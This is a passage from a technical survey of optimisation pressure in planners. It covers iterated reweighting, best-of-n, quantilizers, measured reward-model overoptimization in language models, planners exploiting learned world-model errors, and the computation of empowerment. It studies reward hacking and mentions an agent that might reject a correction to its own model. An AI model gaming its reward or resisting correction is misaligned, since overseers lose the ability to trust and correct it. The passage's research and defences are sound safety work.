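All of these limits measure distance from a base distribution, so they protect the designer only if the base stays put. Suppose a developer samples from the weighted distribution, trains the generator on the results, and uses the new generator as the base for the next round. With perfect training, k rounds give

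$$p_k(h) \;\propto\; p_0(h)\,\exp(kU(h)/T)$$

This is the original weighted distribution at a temperature of T/k. The self-predicting planner reached T = 1 in this way after five rounds at T = 5, and true utility shows what the later rounds cost:

| Rounds at T = 5 | Same as T = | Fakes | True utility | KL from previous round | KL from original base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 1.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
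| 2 | 2.5 | 7% | 2.09 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 32% | 2.35 | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 70% | 1.28 | 0.33 | 4.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 91% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 6.18 |

Each round's generator is at most 0.35 nats from the previous round's. A developer who compared each new generator only with its predecessor would see five small steps, with the last among the smallest.

Best-of-n compounds faster, because if the generator learns to reproduce its own best-of-n samples exactly, k rounds amount to best-of-nᵏ. For example, three rounds of best-of-10 equal one round of best-of-1,000. Cannell's planner, which retrains on its own simulated futures, would compound selection in the same way unless its discriminator improved between rounds.

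### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a planner, called a quantilizer, that caps the probability ratio directly. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks plans by utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples one of the remaining plans in proportion to its base probability. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an argmax planner.

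No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So if c(h) is any cost that is never negative, including one the designer has forgotten,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[c]$$

Suppose each day of fakes brings a fine of 1,000 that the utility function ignores. The base workshop's expected fine is 1 per day. For a quantilizer with q = 10%, the expected fine can be at most 10 per day, and here it is exactly 10. An argmax planner pays 1,000 per day. *when to use quantilization* reports that Taylor also proved that no other rule obtains more utility for a given cap on the probability ratio.

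The workshop happens to suit this rule well:

| Rule | Diamonds | Fakes | Average score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting, best temperature (1.86) | 49% | 21% | 5.00 | 2.43 |
| Best-of-45 | 95% | 4% | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 99% | 1% | 5.07 | 4.95 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 90% | 10% | 5.70 | 4.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | 0% | 100% | 12 | 0 |

Of the three rules, each at its best setting, exponential weighting does worst because it responds to how far the fakes outscore the diamonds. The other two rules use only the ranking, so their results would be the same if the fakes scored 5.1 instead of 12. If the fakes scored 5.1, exponential weighting at T = 0.5 would also make diamonds on 99% of days. The comparison therefore depends on the error being large as well as rare.

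The last row shows how badly a poor choice of q can turn out. Choosing well requires knowing roughly how common the bad plans are. The main objection is that if only one plan in a million works, q has to be about a millionth, and the guarantee then allows a million times the base's expected cost. A critic made a similar point in terms of information, arguing that a quantilizer is much like a perfect optimiser restricted to strategies that fit into log₂(1/q) bits, and that restricting an AI's inputs and outputs had already looked inadequate as a safety measure. The analogy is fair, but whether 10 bits are dangerous depends on what the base distribution contains.

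Selection also compounds across steps. A quantilizer that picks each action from the top 10% can make a 30-step plan up to 10³⁰ times as likely, even though each action was common. Applying the rule to whole plans avoids this but makes sampling much harder. The guarantee also covers only hidden harms. If ordinary plans bring large hidden benefits too, the quantilizer may discard those plans, and the bound doesn't include that loss. Some critics doubt that mild selection helps at all when the goal itself conflicts with people's interests, since a plan needn't be extreme to involve removing someone who obstructs it.

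### Measurements on language models

It is hard to measure the rise and fall in practice because true utility is expensive to observe. Gao and colleagues got around this in 2022 with a stand-in. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges and supplied "gold" scores. They used its verdicts on pairs of answers to train smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then selected answers by the proxies' scores. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

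$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first term is the square-root growth of the bell-curve case. The second is the damage, which Gao and colleagues put down mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at twice that, so the peak comes at a quarter of the divergence that wipes out the whole gain. They chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it held.

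The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and more training comparisons. It peaked at almost the same divergence whether the answers came from a larger or a smaller language model. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d), fitted better. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it halted the policy sooner but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

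Kwa and colleagues point out that this fall is hard to reconcile with their own finding that reward models appear light-tailed, because light-tailed error that is independent of true utility shouldn't produce a fall. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true utility, so that the features a proxy overrates are ones people dislike.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human judgements and training a new proxy during reinforcement learning. If k proxies each cover an equal share of d, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy and that the distances can be added together. Even with these assumptions, it helps distinguish retraining the generator alone, which compounds the errors, from retraining the scorer on the generator's new output, which removes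 some of them.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on human preferences, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

How far to select should depend on how much is known about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the number of comparisons M in the training data. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

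$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With plenty of data this is the bell-curve formula without error. With little data, selecting beyond about log(pM) nats can't raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. The formula gives a ceiling only, so it doesn't predict how fast the gold score falls afterwards.

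They tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each of 128 prompts they generated 8,192 answers and selected among them, both by best-of-n and by exponential weighting. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% as M grows 500-fold. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with consistent labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted equally well, so the exact form remains uncertain. Exponential weighting and best-of-n gave nearly identical fits.

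### Softer and more cautious selection

If true utility has a single peak as selection gets stronger, a developer can use a small set of trusted examples to find the peak and stop strengthening selection there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for this peak. The paper supports the algorithm with a theorem that, under best-of-n and similar rules, average true utility changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger.

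The theorem is too broad because it allows any bounded true utility. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the base or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. Average true utility then rises from 0.41 with one draw to 0.63 with three, falls to 0.29 with 25, and rises again to 0.63 with 100. The result does hold if true utility rises and then falls just once as the score increases. This may be common, but a developer would have to check it.

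Khalaf and colleagues also recommend soft best-of-n, proposed in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). It uses importance sampling with the base as the proposal, so it doesn't always choose the sample with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues' own variant, best-of-Poisson, is simpler because it runs ordinary best-of-n with a random n. If scores are spread evenly, it comes within 0.007 nats of the weighted distribution with the same average score.

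Another approach changes the weights. The algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) weights an answer by how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and gives it no weight if it falls short:

$$w(h) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{U(h)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

β sets how strongly the score affects the weight, and λ makes the average weight 1. In the workshop with β = 0.2, the cut-off is 3.07, and the planner makes diamonds on 96% of days and fakes on 4%. Far above the cut-off, the weight grows in proportion to the score, not exponentially.

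Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it treats every unusual answer as equally suspect. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's squared error from each answer's score. The error tends to be large on unfamiliar answers. They tested this on up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512.

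| Selection by | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on arithmetic. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy keeps improving with n, but in their table it falls by 1.5 points. They trained the small network only on arithmetic questions. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, which is better evidence about the reward model than about the penalty. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of their examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it down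 to 996th.

Selection has similar effects in robot control. Bakshi and Bose's *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies sampling-based control with rewards learned from human preferences. According to a summary in Khattar, Liu and colleagues' *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), such planning can cut the true return by up to 76%, and best-of-n can do worse than taking a single action.

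Khattar and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that had to finish 60 tasks without unsafe contacts. Its controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator scored each for progress and safety. In some runs, they added errors to the simulator. With an accurate simulator, going from one proposal to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With errors, safe completion still rose, to 47.0%, but violations only fell to 9.1%. More selection helped a little on average. It clearly made results worse only in particular groups of tasks, which they picked after seeing the results. In one such group, safe completion dropped from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75.

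Soft best-of-n did somewhat better than always taking the top score. With 75 proposals, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too sluggish, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too responsive, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when the predicted positions of objects were noisy. These are the best results from several settings, and differences of four points are not much larger than the noise. The first two results also exceed the 49.8% that the accurate simulator achieved with ordinary best-of-n. If that isn't due to chance, some of the benefit is unrelated to simulator errors. Even an accurate score covers only the next five movements, so it is still a proxy for finishing the task safely.

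Khattar and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights on safety and progress. They followed *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), which combines several reward models and calibrates the weight of each. The adjustment helped slightly with the over-responsive arm but made both safety and completion worse with the sluggish one.

A stricter filter didn't solve the problem either. When Khattar and colleagues discarded every proposal that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. The simulator had predicted that these choices were safe, so no rule based on its predictions alone could have removed them.

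## How planners exploit errors in a learned world model

The robot arm's filter let unsafe choices through because the simulator was noisy, not because the safety rule was bad. A planner with a perfect utility function can still choose badly because it scores the trajectory its world model predicts, which may differ from the real one.

Suppose the workshop's utility function now counts only real diamonds. The world model has no data on the press above its rated pressure, and it predicts that a day at double pressure yields 12 diamonds. In reality, the press breaks and yields none. If double pressure has the same 0.1% base probability that fakes had before, the planner again chooses it 16% of the time at T = 2 and 91% of the time at T = 1. The weights depend only on the predicted score, regardless of whether the error is in the utility function or the world model.

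The two errors differ in whether the agent can detect them afterwards. An agent that makes glass because it counts glass as diamond gets the result it predicted, so it sees no sign of an error. An agent that expected 12 diamonds and got a broken press can use the discrepancy to correct its world model.

### How a search finds the errors

Researchers usually train a world model on recorded trajectories, but a planner can choose actions unlike the recorded ones. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) argue that this mismatch is why gradient-based planners have performed poorly.

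Long rollouts magnify the model's errors. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 millimetre and stretches the existing error by 10%. After H steps the error is

$$1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + \dots + 1.1^{H-1} = \frac{1.1^H - 1}{0.1}$$

millimetres, which is 36 millimetres after 16 steps and more than a metre after 50. A planner that compares many long rollouts will favour those whose errors happen to carry the predicted state towards the goal.

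A planner can find such errors quickly with gradients, because they let it adjust every number in the plan at once. Suppose that changing any one of 10,000 input numbers by a small amount ε moves the score by ε. Changing them all by ε in random directions typically moves the score by about 100ε, because most of the changes cancel. Changing each in the direction given by the gradient moves it by 10,000ε. A model can therefore be steady under random disturbances and still be easy to mislead with gradients. Adversarial images exploit the same weakness in image classifiers.

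### Does a wrong prediction give the agent a wrong goal?

In an exchange about an AI that learns to make diamonds in a simulation, Cannell listed three things that could go wrong when such an agent moves to the real world: its world model is imperfect, it has too little computing power to plan perfectly, or its utility function is wrong. He claimed that the first two don't in themselves steer a strong optimiser towards a wrong goal. People have imperfect world models too, and they still shape the future. Companies, for example, get better at reducing their tax bills by trial and error, without a perfect model of tax law.

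When two strong chess engines play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are slightly ahead, and they can't both be right. Because each engine heads for positions that it evaluates as good for itself, the game drifts towards the positions where their evaluations disagree most, even if they agree about nearly every position. The writer who gave this example expected that a single agent searching deeply for a solution to a hard problem may similarly find one that works only in its world model.

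An agent could learn to allow for errors in its model, for instance by basing deep plans only on the parts that have proved reliable. But the same writer warned that the agent might avoid correcting the rest. It has to use its current model to predict the results of a correction, so it could reject an accurate one because the predicted results score badly.

The chess argument shows that errors in a world model don't average out when a planner selects among plans, but it doesn't refute Cannell's claim about goals. An agent that breaks its press is still trying to make diamonds, so a better world model would help it succeed, while an agent that values glass would use the better model to make glass.

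A failed plan can still do serious harm, and selecting plans by their predicted utility can make that more likely. Suppose one plan in ten would burst the press and injure someone. The utility function gives injuries an enormous penalty, and the world model predicts 99% of the bursts. For the other 1%, it predicts eight diamonds and no injury, while safe plans yield five diamonds.

| Planner | Chance of injury |
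|---|---|
| Picks a plan at random | 10% |
| Takes the best of 1,000 random plans | 63% |
| Samples from the weighted distribution, T = 2 | 0.5% |
| Samples from the weighted distribution, T = 0.5 | 31% |

The best-of-1,000 planner causes injuries even though no part of this agent favours them. It picks plans whose danger the model fails to predict, because these score higher than any safe plan.

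### More search, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of search. Their main test, Wall, has 148 problems in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner used the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences per round, and the world model was DINO-WM, which predicts features of camera images.

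As the predicted cost kept falling, the plans solved fewer problems: 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. After 30 rounds, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans reflected a real difference in cost. By round 20 that share had dropped to 44%, so the planner was choosing plans mostly based on the model's errors.

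The released training data for Wall is faulty, with the agent moving twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. The model learned to underestimate how far actions move the agent's position, and the planner exploited this by choosing oversized actions. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 82% and the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved. The faulty model's prediction error had looked normal in ordinary testing.

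The effect also occurs on tasks other than Wall. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The cross-entropy method lost 16% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

The predictions were little help in identifying plans that would fail. The best score computed from them separated failing plans from successful ones at 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on the cube task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted end of a failing plan was nearly always as close to the training data as a real image is. A prediction can therefore look realistic and still be wrong about what the planned actions would lead to, which matters for Cannell's argument that more computing power makes a planner's trajectories more realistic.

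### Training the model against its planner

Parthasarathy and colleagues tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM. Online world modelling runs the planner's plans in an accurate simulator and trains the model on the results. Adversarial world modelling, which needs no simulator, slightly changes recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increases the model's error, then trains the model to still predict the recorded next state. That target is slightly wrong, since a changed action can have a different result, but the training makes the model less sensitive to tiny changes.

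They then planned by gradient descent with Adam, a standard optimiser. The table gives success rates in the simulator, first when the agent carried out a single plan and then when it replanned along the way.

| World model | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, single plan | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Online, single plan | 52% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial, single plan | 82% | 70% | 34% |
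| Original, replanning | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Online, replanning | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarial, replanning | 92% | 94% | 94% |

In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the original model's predictions were worse on the planner's trajectories than on expert ones. Both kinds of retraining reversed this. Adversarial training helped the gradient planner on every task. Online training was less reliable, and on PointMaze it also cut the success rate of single plans from the cross-entropy method from 90% to 62%.

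*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner instead. Its method, GRASP, adjusts the states along a plan together with the actions, with a penalty wherever one state doesn't follow from the last. This lets the computer work on all the steps in parallel, but it also means the planner can exploit the model's errors by adjusting the states. A tiny change to a state far from the goal can make the model predict that doing nothing leads straight to the goal.

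GRASP therefore blocks gradients through the states that go into the world model and keeps those through the actions. It also adds random noise to the states to help the search escape dead ends, such as a straight path through a wall. On 40-step Push-T plans, blocking the gradients raised the success rate from 46.6% to 59.0%. The cross-entropy method did slightly better at that length, at 61.4%, but at 60 steps its success rate was 7.2%, compared with 26.2% for GRASP.

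The block is only partial, because after every 100 updates GRASP takes some ordinary gradient steps through the whole rollout. Without those steps, its success rate falls to 1.6%. More importantly, Psenka and colleagues measured success inside the learned world model, where a plan that succeeded only because of the model's errors would still count. Their results therefore show that GRASP searches well, but they don't show that its plans work in the real environment.

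### Planning for bad cases

Another approach is to search for futures in which the plan goes wrong. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) trains an agent on imagined trajectories from a diffusion model guided towards low reward. The method, AD-RRL, aims to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of trajectories, which is equivalent to maximising the average return when an adversary can make any trajectory up to 1/α times as likely. A quantilizer has a similar limit, but it favours good trajectories, making them at most 1/q times as likely. The diffusion model also generates whole trajectories at once, which avoids feeding each prediction back into the model.

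Foffano and colleagues trained agents in simulators with fixed physics, then tested them with different masses, friction or gravity. AD-RRL generally matched or beat the other methods, including PolyGRAD, the diffusion method it builds on. It also lost little performance in the original physics, where it averaged 4,358 on Walker and 3,280 on Hopper, compared with 3,489 and 3,347 for PolyGRAD. In some tests its returns still dropped when the physics changed drastically. The researchers suspect that the guided trajectories rarely include such cases because they have to remain plausible under the learned model.

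Models of traffic underestimate how often people do dangerous things, an error that Zhao and Soatto (2025) address in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*. For each candidate plan, their planner draws two ordinary predictions from a diffusion model and eight that it guides towards a collision with the car. It then picks the plan with the lowest average cost. They tested it in simulations with jaywalkers and drivers who run red lights.

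| How the planner scores a plan | All scenarios | One fast jaywalker | One slow jaywalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary predictions | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| Average over the worst ordinary predictions | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Single worst ordinary prediction | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| Average over the mixture | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 |

Constant pessimism fails with the slow jaywalker because the car can pass safely before the pedestrian reaches its lane, but is likely to hit them if it slows down. In the single-jaywalker tests, using only adversarial predictions scored 62.1, compared with 87.1 for the mixture. The scenarios were built around dangerous behaviour, so the gains don't carry over directly to ordinary traffic. On the standard benchmark, all the comparison methods already scored between 91 and 92.

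### Ensembles, penalties and replanning

The usual defence in reinforcement learning from fixed records is to penalise plans whose results the model can't predict confidently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here r is the predicted reward, u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Engineers commonly estimate u by training an ensemble of models on the same data from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

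Suppose four models predict 12, 0, 10 and 2 diamonds at double pressure, and 5, 5, 4 and 6 at the usual pressure. Double pressure has the higher average, 6 against 5, but its standard deviation is 5.1 against 0.7. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the average gives penalised scores of 0.9 and 4.3 at λ = 1, so an argmax planner keeps to the usual pressure. At λ = 0.2 the scores are 4.98 and 4.86, so the planner chooses double pressure and breaks the press. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such penalties need careful tuning and can restrict later exploration.

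The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that the policy then often gets worse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that disagreement among models can be too high because it also picks up randomness in the world. Disagreement can also be too low when every model learned the same mistake. On Wall, where the fault was in the shared training data, penalising disagreement among five models raised success from 39% to 61%, while correcting the data raised it to 82%.

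A related defence is to keep plans close to the training data. Tian and colleagues tried a crude version, limiting every action to the range in the data. Success rose to 52% on Wall but fell from 64% to 61% on the cube task, where the harmful plans combined ordinary actions and the model mispredicted the combined effects.

The paper's own remedy is to check each plan's actions against its predicted states. A small network estimates the total movement between consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions add up to a different movement. This raised success on Wall to 76% without retraining the world model. However, the planner can also exploit weaknesses in the check, and success fell back to 65% when it ran for 60 rounds instead of 30. On Push-T with another world model, where the planner had rarely found a solution and then lost it, adding the check lowered success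 from 67% to 52%.

Frequent replanning limits how far the agent follows a false prediction. In the Wall tests with replanning, the first plan from the cross-entropy method solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan brought the total to 88%. But if the model stays the same, the next search may find the same error. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses recent prediction errors to estimate a range for the model's current error, then prepares for the worst case within that range. It reacts only after errors appear, and the paper offers no formal safety guarantee. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) acts earlier by treating very uncertain predictions as possible failures and switching to a backup action.

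### What sampling changes

Sampling can make a planner more vulnerable to an uncertain model. If it draws a model from the ensemble along with each trajectory and weights the results exponentially, it treats a favourable model as good luck, just as it did with the boulder. With the four predictions above, equal base probabilities and T = 2, the planner's preference depends heavily on how it handles the disagreement:

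| Treatment of the four predictions | Odds |
|---|---|
| Weight each model's trajectory separately | 10.7 to 1 for double pressure |
| Average the predictions, then weight | 1.6 to 1 for double pressure |
| Average, subtract the standard deviation, then weight | 5.5 to 1 for the usual pressure |

The penalty in the last row has the same effect as multiplying the base probability of each plan by exp(−λu/T).

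Exponential weighting alone doesn't protect against model errors either. On the Wall task, path integral control lost 68% of the problems it had solved, a larger share than the cross-entropy method lost. But path integral control also centres each round's candidates on the previous round's plan, so the effects of selection compound across rounds. Tian and colleagues didn't test a planner that samples only once from a fixed base distribution.

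Such a planner should do better because a learned world model is usually least accurate where it has little data, and a generator trained on the same recordings seldom proposes trajectories there. The limits on how much probability a bad trajectory can gain also apply to these errors. The planner loses this advantage when the recordings are wrong, as they were on Wall. Cannell's planner could also lose it by retraining on trajectories from its own world model, because without checks against reality, the generator would learn to propose plans that work only in the model.

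## What empowerment measures and how it is computed

Every planner so far has needed someone to write or train its utility function. Empowerment is a score that an agent can compute from its world model, possible actions and sensors, and it measures how much the agent could affect what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) to avoid writing a new utility function for every task. Their motto is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They pointed out that people want money, and players of the board game Othello want positions with many legal moves, even before they know how they will use them.

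### Information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A choice among k equally likely outcomes has an entropy of log₂ k bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later observation S, it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

H(S) is the entropy of the observation before one knows the action, and H(S|A) is the average entropy that remains once one knows it. Suppose a robot sets a switch to on or off with equal probability, and a lamp is on whenever the switch is on and off otherwise. H(S) is 1 bit and H(S|A) is 0, so the action carries 1 bit of information about the lamp.

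A robot that always leaves the switch on conveys no information, although it could by varying its actions. Channel capacity measures the most it could convey, which is the maximum mutual information between its actions and the sensor reading over all possible distributions of actions. The term comes from telecommunications, where it means the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the actions are the message sent, and the sensor reading is the message received.

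Klyubin and colleagues define the n-step empowerment of a state s as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the observation that follows it:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

The action distribution that achieves the maximum serves only to measure the state's empowerment. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress that an agent driven by empowerment does not follow this distribution when it acts. It typically computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and goes to the one with the most. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) notes that because empowerment is a property of the state, an agent can increase it only by moving to a more empowered state.

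### Counting reachable cells

In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. H(S) is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes.

Suppose the robot stands on a large grid and its sensor reports its position. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay still. There are 25 possible two-step sequences, but they end in only 13 different cells: the starting cell, its four neighbours, the four diagonal cells and the four cells two steps away in a straight line. The robot's two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, it can reach only six cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

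Taking the maximum changes the result even in this example. If the robot picked its 25 sequences with equal probability, the mutual information would be only 3.54 bits in the open and 2.11 bits in the corner, because many sequences end in the same few cells.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid and looked five steps ahead. Without the box, the robot can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits near the box. A box that the robot can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can also choose where the box ends up. But if the sensor reports only the robot's position, the pushable box makes no difference. Designers who use empowerment therefore still have to decide what the sensor reports and how many steps to consider.

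### Why chance doesn't count

Suppose the robot's sensor also reads a display that shows one of 1,024 numbers at random. The number of possible observations after two steps rises from 13 to 13,312. H(S) rises by 10 bits, but H(S|A) rises by the same amount because no action affects the number, so empowerment stays at 3.70 bits.

Randomness in the effects of the robot's actions reduces empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite of its switch setting 10% of the time, the robot can still get either outcome, but the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. If this happens half the time, the capacity is zero.

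An agent that can react to chance has more control than one that commits to a fixed sequence of actions. So *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) replaces these sequences with skills, which are policies that choose actions as the situation develops. Empowerment then measures how many skills with reliably different results the agent could carry out.

### Finding the maximum

The standard method for a finite set of actions is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use it as follows:

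1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, compute the KL divergence of its predicted outcomes from the average outcomes of all sequences at their current probabilities. This measures how distinctive its results are.
3. Multiply each sequence's probability by the exponential of its divergence, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the average divergence stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

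This is exponential weighting again, with the last round's probabilities as the base distribution, distinctiveness as the utility and a temperature of 1.

In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. When all actions are equally likely, they carry only 0.08 bits. The last action's outcome has a probability of 1%, so its divergence is log 100, and the algorithm multiplies the action's probability by 100. It multiplies the probability of each of the other 99 actions by 1/0.99. After rescaling, the last action has a probability of 50% and the others share the remaining 50%, so the empowerment is 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct outcomes. One round is enough whenever the world is deterministic, but the algorithm usually needs more when there is noise.

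Given correct transition probabilities, the algorithm can approximate the true capacity to any desired accuracy, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with n. On the grid, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps.

### Cheaper estimates and their errors

In a deterministic world, the agent can estimate empowerment by trying a random sample of action sequences and counting the different outcomes. Salge and colleagues show that this underestimates empowerment when some outcomes are hard to find. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and a random sequence leads to one of them 91% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time. A hundred samples find about 6.7 outcomes on average, which gives roughly 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. An agent using this estimate tends to prefer states whose outcomes it can reach in several ways. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage,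 because the agent can still reach such an outcome if one route is blocked. In a noisy world, counting overestimates empowerment because it includes outcomes that chance produced.

When states are continuous, step 2 of Blahut–Arimoto involves an integral over all possible outcomes. Jung and colleagues estimate it by drawing 200 outcomes for each action sequence from the world model. The amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of sequences, and the estimates contain random errors. In a test with a simulated bicycle, their agent kept its balance when the bicycle started tipping one way but fell when it started tipping the other way at the same speed. With more samples, the agent kept its balance in both cases.

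Variational lower bounds avoid listing all the sequences. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A|S), the reduction in uncertainty about the action after seeing the result. One trains a network q, called a decoder, to guess the action sequence from the outcome:

$$I(A;S) \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A \mid S)\big]$$

The two sides are equal if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the grid robot is equally likely to choose any of 13 sequences, one for each reachable cell, and the decoder always gives the correct sequence a probability of 90%. The bound is then 3.70 + log₂ 0.9, or 3.55 bits.

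A second gap arises because the robot's distribution of actions may not be the best one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the mutual information under an agent's current policy can never exceed its empowerment. Both gaps make the estimate too low, possibly by different amounts in different states, so the agent may prefer the wrong state. Testing the decoder on its training examples can also make the estimate too high.

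For robots with continuous motor commands, a common shortcut treats the effect of small changes in the commands as linear and the noise as bell-shaped. The channel then splits into independent directions, and an algorithm called water-filling divides a fixed total signal power among them. It gives direction i a power of μ − Nᵢ, or zero if that is negative, where Nᵢ is the noise relative to how strongly the commands act in that direction, and μ is chosen so that the powers add up to the total. With noise levels of 1 and 3 and a total power of 4, μ is 4, the powers are 3 and 1, and the capacity is ½ log₂(4/1) + ½ log₂(4/3), or 1.21 bits. The shortcut is fast but unreliable for large movements or sudden contacts, where the effects aren't linear.

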